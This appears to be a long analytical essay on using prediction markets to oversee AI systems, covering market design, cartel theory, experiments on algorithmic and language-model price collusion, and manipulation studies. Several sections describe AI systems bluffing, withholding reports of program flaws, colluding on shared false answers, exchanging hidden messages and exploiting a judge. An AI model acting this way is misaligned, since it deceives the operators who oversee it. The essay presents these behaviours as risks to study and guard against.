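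Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that if a market has no fixed last trade and traders hold independent pieces of information, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. A trader whose next trade would reveal the last of the information could do better by bluffing and trading again later.

Several models testing the same program therefore have good reason to report promptly, but models that each know a different part of it have reason to hold back, and serious flaws often arise where separately written parts meet. Many real cases fall between the two that the theorems cover, because models may have some information in common and some that is theirs alone.

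### Whether the price gets there in the end

Delay matters less if the price eventually reflects the participants' combined information. The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that whether it does depends on the contract, also called a security. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) restates the theorem and extends it to markets with several contracts.

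The condition is separability. A contract is separable if traders can all agree on its value only when their pooled information supports that value. It is not separable if, under some set of starting beliefs, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount v whatever private information they receive, even though pooling that information could show that it is worth something else.

By Ostrovsky's theorem, when traders take turns indefinitely under a market scoring rule, the price approaches its fully informed value in every equilibrium if and only if the contract is separable. The proof first shows that prices must settle. If they settled on the wrong value of a separable contract, at least one trader's information would imply a different price. That trader could profit by repeatedly correcting the market price, which can't happen in equilibrium.

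A contract on whether two formats match fails the test. When both formats are equally likely, Alice and Bob each think the program has an even chance of working, whichever format they used themselves. Neither moves the price from 0.5, though together they know the answer. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan give an election example with the same structure. A voter in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win the state's caucus, and an analyst in Washington knows whether a win there would lead to national victory or defeat. Each puts the candidate's chance of election at one half, so neither trades.

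With the 60 percent chance used earlier, the price does move, and honest traders would reach the truth in two steps. But the contract still isn't separable, because separability has to hold for every set of starting beliefs. This strictness makes sense because trading changes what traders believe about each other, and those new beliefs could leave them stuck before they reach the truth.

The contract on two flaws passes. If Alice's module is sound, she knows the contract is worth nothing, so the traders can't all agree on any other value. Traders in that market can therefore delay revealing the truth by bluffing, but they can't hide it forever.

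The theorem sets no time limit and applies only in equilibrium, and it is an open question whether these markets always have one. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan also prove a version for myopic traders, who report what they currently believe at every turn. These traders reach the fully informed price in a finite number of rounds, but again only if the contract is separable. So training AI systems to look only one step ahead removes bluffing and delay, but it doesn't fix the problem of a contract that isn't separable.

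### Choosing the contracts

An operator can often repair such a contract by adding others. In the election example, a second contract on the Iowa caucus lets the voter trade there. The analyst sees the price change, works out the national result and trades on that.

In the two-format case, the operator could replace the contract on whether the program works with a contract on each half's format. Alice and Bob can then each earn an average of $67.30 for revealing their own format. Neither gains by waiting, because neither needs the other's information to profit. The operator combines the two answers itself. It pays an average of about $135 instead of $69, but no longer relies on a first trader who earns $1.93.

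This works because the operator knows which facts matter and who has them. Without that knowledge, the operator can need an unmanageable number of contracts. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan consider markets that must reveal the chance of an event however the information is divided among traders. Such a market needs at least n − 1 contracts, where n is the number of possible situations in which the event happens or the number in which it doesn't, whichever is smaller. Twenty relevant yes-or-no features of a program give 1,048,576 possible situations. If the program is unsafe in half of them, the operator needs at least 524,287 contracts.

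A single contract is enough to reveal what the traders know if the operator knows what each of them might have learned and those facts would together leave nothing uncertain. The contract assigns a different power of ten to every fact that a trader might know and pays the sum of the amounts assigned to the true facts. For example, let format A be worth 1 dollar in Alice's half and 100 in Bob's, and format B be worth 10 in Alice's half and 1,000 in Bob's. A final price of 1,001 dollars shows that Alice used A and Bob used B. People might find this contract baffling, but AI traders could probably price it. The harder requirement is a list of everything the AI systems might know, which an operator overseeing a stronger model is unlikely to have.

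### Choosing the order and the number of turns

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions under which traders in an ordinary market scoring rule report honestly and without delay. Traders must report in a fixed order, each may report only once and influence others only through that report, and each must expect that listening to others won't reduce its winnings. They also design markets that don't need these conditions, but the operator's largest possible loss is higher. They prove that no smaller increase would be enough.

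Giving each participant one turn in a fixed order prevents bluffing and waiting, and an operator can impose this on AI systems more easily than on people. However, it doesn't change how the money is divided. Alice won't spend $5 of computing time checking her format to earn $1.93, so Bob won't have her information to combine with his own. Raising b to about 260 would cover her costs but pay Bob about $175 on average.

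Limiting each participant to one turn also prevents it from reporting anything it learns later. An AI system that found a serious flaw after its turn would have no way to be paid for reporting it.

### Making late trades worth less

Instead of limiting turns, the operator can shrink the payments as trading goes on. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose multiplying gains and losses by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, each time Alice and Bob have both traded. A trader who bluffs then loses money at full stakes and wins it back at reduced stakes.

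For two traders with independent information, they prove that discounting brings the price toward its fully informed value at an exponential rate. After one trade each, the share of the information still missing from the price is at most

(1 − C)/(1 − δ),

where C is the complementarity coefficient. For the program with two flaws, a discount of 0.5 guarantees that no more than 47 percent is missing, and a discount of 0.1 lowers this to 26 percent. At 0.9, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing at this stage. For the two formats, even the harshest discount can't bring the bound below 94 percent. The guarantee is weakest where the temptation to wait is strongest, though actual behavior may be better than the bound.

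*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* compares three payment schemes for forecasters who plan ahead and also favors a discounted market scoring rule, which it finds suitable for almost all prediction settings.

Discounting causes problems when information arrives late or someone has an outside stake in the price. With δ at 0.5, five exchanges reduce the stakes to 1/32 of their original size, so thorough checks that take a long time earn very little. By then, pushing the price to 0.8 when the true chance is 0.5 costs about 70 cents instead of 22 dollars, so a patient manipulator would wait until the end. The operator can guard against this by closing the market before the stakes become too small.

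### Showing or hiding who traded

When traders hold results from separate tests of one program, they don't need to know who moved the price. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that Bob learns as much from Alice's honest price as he would from her test result. With complements, knowing who moved the price can matter a great deal. In a market with many traders, Bob must know that Alice caused a rise to 0.6 to infer from it that the other half uses format A. Hiding her name protects her from giving Bob his $67.30, but it may also prevent the two facts from ever being combined.

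Anonymous trading also makes a limit of one turn hard to enforce, because a model with two accounts could bluff from one and correct the price from the other. An operator who runs all the AI systems can avoid this by privately recording who made each trade.

The same record lets the operator reward each trade separately in training. A bluff that loses $40.50 then counts as a loss no matter how much the model wins back later, and an honest trade earns more than passing, which earns nothing. Training would therefore favor trading honestly and without delay, even when the information is complementary. But if the operator trains several models this way and keeps the one with the highest total winnings, that choice again favors models that wait or bluff.

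## Whether AI participants would in fact collude

AI systems could often earn more as a coalition than separately, but they might not form one or keep to it. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely they are to collude. Most of the experimental evidence comes from economists, who have studied algorithms that trade assets and language models that set prices.

### Can an operator keep capable systems from cooperating?

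Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that an operator can get reliable answers from AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some systems would propose answers and others would look for mistakes. A false answer would survive only if every critic let it pass, so one honest critic could expose the others. The essay adapts part of his earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

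Drexler accepts that AI systems might collude under some conditions, but he thinks the operator controls most of those conditions. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, see one another's actions and interact repeatedly. It is harder among many systems with different training, information and aims, especially if they communicate only through narrow channels and answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Such a system may not know which other systems are involved or what they have been told. Drexler adds that operators would want most of these conditions anyway, because varied proposers give better answers, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that starts afresh each time gives more stable results.

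Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, thinks an operator is overconfident to assume it has blocked every way for twenty much smarter systems to cooperate when they would all benefit. In his view, the systems don't need similar goals, because some bargain usually suits all of them unless their goals are exact opposites. They don't need a shared history either, because each could predict how the others will reason, then cooperate with those that seem likely enough to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such a bargain because they can't predict the systems well enough.

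The AI critics and auditors in Drexler's proposal would have opposing tasks, and if payments between two systems added up to zero, one would gain exactly what the other lost. But the systems might still share an interest outside the market, such as not being switched off. Yudkowsky worries that training AI systems to catch one another's lies teaches them to think about deception.

Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler's argument. For example, two copies might each know about a flaw in a program. If both stay silent, each earns 15 points. If only one reports the flaw, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. If both report it, each earns 5. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever that choice is. But a copy might expect that, whichever choice it makes, the other will make the same one with probability r. Silence then earns 15r on average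 and reporting earns 30(1 − r) + 5r, so silence is better whenever r is above 0.75. The copies can reach this conclusion without messages, memory or threats.

Drexler agrees that an operator should often count several copies of a model as one source of information. Fifty copies of one model and one copy of another would then count as two participants rather than fifty-one. Models from different developers would count separately, but they learn from much of the same text and may reason alike.

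Yudkowsky grants that less capable systems might fail to cooperate, though he doubts that they would be useful enough to prevent disaster. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Their dispute is over whether an operator could still give the systems enough reason to defect if they were much more capable than the operator.

### What holds a cartel together

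Economists usually explain cartels by supposing that each member compares what it could gain by defecting once with what it would lose if the others then stopped cooperating. This explanation doesn't assume that members can read one another's minds.

Recall the market in which each contract pays a dollar per bug in a new program. People expect 50 bugs, the true number is 60, and every contract ordered raises the price by 5 cents. Now let two traders know the true number. If they compete, each orders about 67 contracts, the price rises to $56.67 on average, and each makes $222. If they act as one trader, each orders only 50, the price rises to $55, and each makes $250. But one of them could order 75 while the other sticks to 50, and make $281. (Kyle's market maker would adjust the 5 cents to the traders' behavior, but here it stays fixed.)

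Call the profit from colluding C, the profit from defecting once D, and the profit from competing N. Let δ be the weight a trader puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. If any defection ends the cartel for good, the cartel holds when

D − C ≤ (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from defecting once, here $31. The right side is the discounted value of the later profits that the defector loses. In the example, the cartel holds if δ is at least 0.53. If δ is 0.9, a defector loses $250 in later profits, eight times what it gains. A myopic participant has a δ of zero, so the threat of losing later profits can't keep it in the cartel.

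The threat also depends on the other trader noticing the defection. If it notices only one defection in ten, the expected loss at a δ of 0.9 falls to $25, and defecting becomes profitable. A defection may be hard to notice, because the defector orders only 25 extra contracts in a market where noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100.

An operator can make defection more attractive by offering a reward to any member who exposes the cartel. The reward adds to the left side of the condition. The table assumes that defections are always noticed.

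| Traders in the cartel | Gain from defecting once | Later profits lost, δ = 0.9 | Reward needed to break the cartel | Lowest δ at which it holds with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $31 | $250 | $219 | 0.53 |
| 5 | $80 | $400 | $320 | 0.64 |
| 10 | $101 | $301 | $200 | 0.75 |
| 20 | $113 | $184 | $71 | 0.85 |

Larger cartels need more patient members. But the reward needed to break a cartel doesn't fall steadily as the cartel grows, because five traders compete much more fiercely than two and each has more to lose if the cartel ends. Members' patience affects the required reward even more than their number does. If they are very patient (δ = 0.99), the operator would have to offer more than $1,900 to break the cartel of twenty. With very large rewards, members could take turns exposing the cartel and share the money.

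A newcomer can undermine collusion more than a reward can. Suppose a third trader learns the true number and refuses to cooperate with the original two. If all three compete, each makes $125. If the original pair still orders as one trader, the newcomer buys more because the price is lower, and each member of the pair makes only $111. Among ten informed traders, a cartel that orders as one trader must include at least nine of them for its members to gain.

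This supports Drexler's point about numbers, provided that the newcomer knows what the cartel knows.

### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Learning algorithms can reach the same result as a cartel without doing any of these calculations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts such algorithms in place of the informed traders in a market like Kyle's. The main version has two of them, and both know what the asset is worth. The same traders meet every round, each time with a new asset.

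Dou and colleagues changed Kyle's market in two ways. They added investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below the usual level and selling when it is above. They also had the market maker try to avoid a large inventory as well as set an accurate price. When there are many of these investors, informed traders can trade heavily, and the price closely tracks what they do.

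The traders use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates of how much every possible order would earn in every situation, including later profits. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

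Here α is how quickly new experience replaces old, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on the future, set at 0.95. A situation consists of the last price and the true values of the last asset and the current one. The traders can't communicate and don't know who else is trading.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market, stopping each one once the traders' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. They measured collusion on a scale from 0, for ordinary competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise and many of the investors who ignore news, collusion averaged about 0.75. Profits were about 10 percent higher than under competition, a large part of the possible gain. In the bug market, even a perfect cartel would raise profits by only 12.5 percent.

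The traders in that market had learned to punish each other for defecting. When the researchers forced one trader to order more than usual for a single round, it made extra money at the other's expense. In the next round both traders ordered heavily and earned less than usual, and then they gradually returned to holding back. The informed traders reacted the same way when noise traders unexpectedly moved the price far enough, even though neither informed trader had defected. Tiny disturbances caused no reaction, and larger ones of quite different sizes all caused the same reaction.

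The traders learn this behavior in stages. Early on, when everyone orders at random, large orders look profitable. As the random orders stop, the traders all place large orders against one another, earn little, and lower their estimates of how profitable large orders are. Eventually small orders look better when the last price move was moderate. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, which reinforces the pattern. After a big price move, large orders still look best, and this acts as the punishment.

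The collusion disappeared when the traders could no longer see the last price, and it grew stronger when they had a longer history. Both results support Drexler's advice to limit memory and make actions hard to observe.

But collusion also arose in noisy markets where punishment was impossible, because the traders shared an error. If one trader in the bug market orders 50 contracts and noise traders happen to buy 150, the other informed trader loses $281 by ordering 75 but only $125 by ordering 50. After a few such losses, a Q-learning trader's estimate for the large order may be so low that it never tries the order again and never corrects the estimate. An overestimate after a lucky gain does get corrected, because the trader keeps placing the order and soon learns what it really earns. Both traders therefore end up too cautious, which is profitable for both.

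| | Collusion by punishment | Collusion by shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | Much noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| Response when one trader orders more | Both order heavily in the next round | None |
| Effect of more noise | Weaker | Stronger |
| Effect of more weight on the future | Stronger | Little change |
| Effect of more informed traders | Weaker | Weaker |

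Both kinds leave the price less informative and further from the asset's true value. In the bug market, when the true value is $60, a perfect cartel of two leaves the price at $55 on average instead of $56.67. In one market that Dou and colleagues simulated, two algorithms each earned about 54 units per round, and the investors who ignored news lost the combined 108. An operator running a market only among AI systems would have to supply that money itself.

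Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that these traders have neither an agreement nor any intent. The lack of agreement and intent matters for the law, but an operator who wants an accurate price is no better off if nobody intended the error.

A better objection is that Q-learning is simple. A trader that recognized the shared error could order more and keep the extra profit indefinitely, because nobody would punish it. More capable AI systems should therefore be less prone to this kind of collusion, but at least as good at punishing defectors.

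### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Q-learning algorithms need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Language models can start setting prices right away, so the researchers tested whether they collude too.

In each run, two copies of GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Each was instructed to maximize long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or that the other seller was an AI system. The two could communicate only through their prices.

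The demand formula implies that each product, which costs 1 to make, would sell for about 1.47 if the sellers competed and about 1.92 if one company owned both. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between competition and monopoly. The other version told the model not to do anything that undermined profitability, and prices were much higher, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Total profits in those runs came close to a monopolist's.

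The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences about price wars in the notes, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of the same runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. The models also tended to follow a rival's price changes, both up and down, and the response faded over several rounds. This fits the theory of cartels, in which members keep prices high because they expect retaliation if they cut them.

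When Fish and colleagues told both sellers to prefer profits received sooner, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. This result also doesn't fit the theory, in which the instruction should lower δ and weaken the cartel. An operator therefore can't rely on making a language model myopic by instructing it to prefer earlier profits.

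Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when one seller had a better product. The random changes were a weaker test than the noise in Dou and colleagues' market, because the sellers could still see each other's prices. Fish and colleagues found similar results in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The tendency remained after two years of progress in AI models. GPT-5.2, a newer model, charged an average of 1.79 when both sellers had the instruction to protect profitability.

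One test paired a seller told to protect profitability with a seller reminded that low prices sell more. Both still charged more than competition would allow. The seller with the reminder charged less and made more money, and its rival charged less than it did against a seller with its own instructions. The less cooperative seller therefore weakened the collusion but didn't end it. Both sellers used GPT-4, so the test varied their instructions but not their training and information, which Drexler recommends varying.

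Language models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran companies and chose how much of several goods to produce. With memory of earlier rounds, the companies came to specialize in different goods, although they couldn't communicate directly. AI reviewers could similarly divide up the programs to check and never question each other's verdicts.

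### From a high price to a false answer

None of these experiments tested whether AI systems would agree to give the same false answer. The trading algorithms held back orders, so the price moved in the right direction but not far enough. The language models charged high prices that any customer could see. Whether a group that cooperates for profit would also give false answers depends partly on how the operator pays its members.

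In Kyle's market every contract sells at the same price, so ordering more makes all of them more expensive, and a cartel profits by ordering less. In Hanson's logarithmic market, buying more doesn't raise the price of shares already bought, so a coalition doesn't have this reason to hold back. AI systems that had learned to maximize their joint profit in that market would therefore give the operator an accurate price if an outside fact settled the bets, but not if the last participant's report settled them.

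Colluders also have to settle on the same lie. This is easy when one choice is obvious. Sellers who want to cooperate can all raise their prices, and participants asked whether a program is safe can all say "safe" if they all gain when programs ship. But a question such as why a program crashed has many possible false answers, and different models that couldn't communicate would often choose different ones. Copies of one model might well choose the same one. Hidden messages between systems would make agreement easier in all these cases.

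One defector can do more damage to a shared lie than to a price-fixing agreement. Customers who discover that two sellers are overcharging may still have to buy from one of them. An operator who receives proof of a security hole can reject the program, and the other systems then lose everything they hoped to gain from it. Drexler's argument is strongest when a single system has evidence that the operator can check. If the operator has only the systems' answers, and nine are 99 percent while one is 5 percent, it may decide that the outlier is mistaken.

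The operator can also make punishment harder by keeping each system's reports secret from the others and clearing every system's memory between questions. Dou and colleagues' traders stopped colluding when they could no longer see the last price, and Fish and colleagues' sellers could retaliate only because they saw each other's prices. Secrecy is harder to maintain in a market that shows everyone the current price, because participants can tell from a sudden change that someone has defected, even if they can't tell who.

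Secrecy doesn't prevent errors that systems learn separately. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. Models that train against the same judge could likewise each discover the same false argument that convinces the judge. Each would use it even if the others didn't, so there would be no agreement for a defector to break. A reward for exposing the falsehood wouldn't help unless the judge could recognize the exposure as correct, so the operator would still have to check some answers against facts that the models can't influence.

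## What experiments and real markets show about manipulation and about who stays

A group that agrees on a false answer still has to keep other traders from correcting the price. Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts that some of those traders will profit by correcting it, while Glosten and Milgrom's predicts that the less informed among them will lose money and leave. Researchers have tested the first prediction by paying people to distort prices and by placing misleading bets themselves. Evidence on the second comes mostly from trading records on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange.

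### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published an early test of manipulation in 2006. Their asset could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other wrong amount, so together they knew the answer. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way the manipulators would push and allowed for it.

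An operator also needs to know whether manipulators can fool people who only watch the price. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) had observers guess whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three, and the observers had none. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value, which the experimenters chose without regard to the true value. Prices reflected only part of what the traders knew but still helped the observers. Although the manipulators tried to move prices, the observers' guesses got no worse.

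Deck and colleagues describe both experiments as showing only that manipulators did no harm, though Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, counts them as confirming that manipulators improve prices. The manipulators shared a goal but bore their own trading losses, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others. Copies of one AI model might not hold back like this.

### A manipulator who knows the answer

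Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to make manipulation as likely as possible to succeed. In each three-minute round, eight traders, each with 300 units of money, traded an asset worth 0 or 100. Their clues were again right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, for example, the traders' combined information justified a price of 94. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two outcomes, and their payments worked like a proper scoring rule.

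A single manipulator took part in 16 of the 20 rounds of one session. The manipulator knew the asset's true value, had 1,200 units of money (a third of the total) and earned nothing from trading. The manipulator's pay depended only on the average percentage the forecasters put on the wrong outcome. An average of 50 percent earned $6.25, and 100 percent would have earned $12.50.

The table shows how closely prices and forecasts followed the traders' combined information. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

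| Session | Prices | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulators, but as much money as with one | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulators | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on the forecasters' experience |

The second session shows that the extra money alone didn't cause the damage. With manipulators present, forecasters learned nothing from the price, and inexperienced ones tended to bet on the wrong outcome. The honest traders lost an average of 9 percent of their money. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of their rounds, although they had no incentive to, so their losses couldn't have rewarded anyone for correcting the price.

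This doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, whose traders can pay to find out more. Deck and colleagues gave each trader one weak clue and no way to get another, while the manipulator knew the answer. AI systems that wrote a program and are the only ones who know its flaws would have a similar advantage. The experiment was small, with one session for each condition and four people taking turns as the manipulator. It shows that a rich and fully informed manipulator can ruin a market, but not how often that would happen.

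The manipulators left traces. They took part in 57 percent of the trades but made only 22 percent of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between waiting buy and sell offers still pointed toward the truth, and the most successful forecasters paid attention to it. Trading was also heavier, with about 26 trades per round instead of 16. An operator could watch for both signs, but a manipulator who knew this could post misleading offers too. Hanson's logarithmic market also has no waiting offers to inspect, because the market maker fills every order at once.

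### What suspicion costs

A market can also fail because the people who read it don't trust it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), each session had eight traders and four managers. There were three possible states of the world, each with its own contract, and the traders together knew which was true. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 units if the policy fitted the true state and lost 400 if it didn't, but could take a safe 100 by voting for no change. In some rounds, two of the traders gained 1,000 if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

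Without manipulators, the contract with the highest price was the right one in more than 90 percent of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75 percent when everybody knew they were there, and to 68 percent when the other participants knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of manipulators. The difference between 75 and 68 percent fits the theoretical result of Chen and colleagues that a manipulator does less harm when others know about its outside stake.

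Following the price was still worthwhile. A manager who always did so would have earned an average of 200 units at 75 percent accuracy and 144 at 68 percent, while the safe option paid 100. But the managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and on average they earned less than the safe option would have paid. Even in rounds without manipulators, managers who suspected manipulation gave up 37 percent of what they could have gained. An operator therefore needs to measure how often its market is right, because it can lose as much by distrusting a good price as by trusting a bad one.

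### Random bets on 817 markets

Outside the laboratory, the effects of most known manipulation attempts faded quickly. In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer placed and then canceled large bets on racehorses, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. During the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members urging them to bet in a newspaper's prediction market. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* describes this case and another in which a candidate's price soon dropped back after someone pushed it from about 41 cents to nearly 49. But nobody knows what the prices in such cases would have been without the manipulation.

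In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) solved this problem by choosing their bets at random. They used Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users, who traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they either bought "yes" shares until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares until it had fallen by 5 points, or did nothing. They recorded each market's price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the bets contained no information, the 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups would have closed if the markets had corrected all their errors.

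| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

Some markets had closed by the sixtieth day, which moved their prices to nearly 0 or 100 percent regardless of what the researchers had done. In the 771 markets still open, 59 percent of the shock remained.

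The bets were also cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 2 dollars to move (200 units of the site's currency at the time). So for 2 dollars or less, somebody who knew nothing about a question could shift its published probability by several points for two months. This was possible even though events priced at 40 percent on Manifold happened about 40 percent of the time, and automated traders that looked for mispriced markets did much of the trading.

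Some markets resisted better than others:

| Characteristic of the market | Shock remaining after a week, if present or above the median | If absent or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| The same question appears on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site | 53% | 77% |
| Trading in the previous day | 49% | 81% |
| Number of traders | 67% | 83% |
| Number of comments | 69% | 84% |
| Total amount traded | 69% | 81% |

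All the differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in ways that the researchers didn't measure. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the shock remained after a week.

Manifold later offered some markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in 110 of these, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups shrank but remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 43 percent of the shock had disappeared, compared with 51 percent in the main experiment. The second sample is too small to show which kind of market resists manipulation better, but real money didn't eliminate the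 false prices. The researchers expect that a push of the same size would last even longer on a very large exchange, because undoing it would cost more.

### Why a small push lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. In their model, a trader who starts with an estimate of their own ends up believing

λ × price + (1 − λ) × own estimate,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the trader learns from the price. Say the price of a contract was 0.50 and somebody pushes it to 0.55. A trader with an estimate of 0.50 and a λ of zero sees an error of 5 points, and in a logarithmic market with b at 100 expects to earn about 50 cents by correcting it. With a λ of 0.8, the same trader now believes 0.54 and expects to earn about 2 cents. At a λ of 1, nobody corrects anything. Limited budgets matter too. In the researchers' simulations, eleven cautious traders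 who learned nothing from the price still undid only about 40 percent of the push.

This result is awkward for AI oversight. A weaker AI system that trades after a stronger one avoids large losses by staying close to the price, and training it on its winnings will teach it to do so. But the more the AI systems in a market defer to the price, the longer a false price will last.

Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets worked partly because they were small. A move from 50 to 55 percent looks plausible, but a jump to 90 would make people ask what had happened. They also think a real manipulator could do better than they did by betting repeatedly, varying the amounts and posting comments.

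When a decision depends on a price threshold, a small change in price can be enough to flip it. Suppose an operator ships a program if its market price for "safe" is above 95 percent, and the right price is 94. At b = 100, moving the price from 94 to 96 costs a manipulator about 45 cents on average. Another trader could earn the same amount on average by moving it back, but would need to be confident in an estimate that differs from the market's by 2 points. If checking the program costs a dollar, no trader would do it to earn 45 cents.

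The Metaculus result suggests a remedy: giving traders an estimate that doesn't depend on the market. An operator could ask several models for their probabilities before they see any price, then publish the average next to the price. *Foresight Arena*, a system for scoring AI forecasters by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), has a suitable procedure in which each forecaster submits a scrambled version of its answer before the deadline and unscrambles it afterward, so nobody can copy anyone else or change an answer later.

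An operator can also repeat Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on its own markets by moving some prices at random, where no decision depends on them, and measuring how much of each change remains. This would show how large an error its traders tend to leave uncorrected.

### Who wins on real exchanges

Most people who trade on Polymarket lose money. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, is the largest study and covers 588 million trades worth $67 billion. It found that the top 1 percent of winning users took 76.5 percent of the profits. The Edge Singapore, citing this research, reports that about 69 percent of traders have lost money since 2022, while *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), in Investments & Wealth Review, reports that about 40 percent are in profit.

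The winners tend to act like market makers. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept the offers they see. FlowingData's *more people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Washington Post, adds that many of the biggest winners appear to be professionals who place thousands or even millions of automated bets.

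A market's prices can be accurate even when many of its traders lose money. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trades on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 American election. People who traded only once had the lowest returns, and 73 percent of what they bet was on Kamala Harris. People who traded more than 5,000 times had the highest returns and accounted for 79 percent of the money traded. Among people who traded more than 100 times, the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. Crane and Strumpf conclude that a small group of profit-motivated traders sets the price and that everyone else's preferences hardly affect it.

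The accuracy score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three forecasts based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which caps each trader's stake in a contract at $850, scored 0.219. This fits the idea that traders need large budgets to correct a price.

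But all these scores come from one election. The markets gave Donald Trump a chance 5 to 10 points higher than the leading forecasts did, and he won, so the markets would have scored better even if the extra points had been a mistake. The poor returns of one-time traders also reflect Harris's defeat. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where traders put in less than $250,000 altogether, Kalshi did worse than a poll-based forecast, with a score of 0.241 against 0.192 (lower is better). That result is more relevant to small markets run by an operator.

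### Insiders, and traders who move the outcome

Some of the winners seem to have known the outcome in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in markets on military action won 52 percent of the time. A longshot is a bet priced as unlikely to win, so a success rate that high suggests inside information, although it doesn't identify which bettors had it. In April 2026, according to the collective, American authorities charged a member of the military who had allegedly used classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

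In AI oversight, the operator most wants to hear from insiders, such as a model that bets on flaws in a program it wrote. But evidence from the exchanges shows that insiders can win a great deal without making the price very informative. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on when an event will happen. Bets on timing moved 836 million dollars between accounts, and the top 1 percent of winners took 80 percent of the profit. Between 1.4 and 3.8 percent of regular traders seem to have had skill at these bets. Yet prices carried little information about the date, and forecasts that used both the current price and the skilled accounts' trades were no better than forecasts from the price alone.

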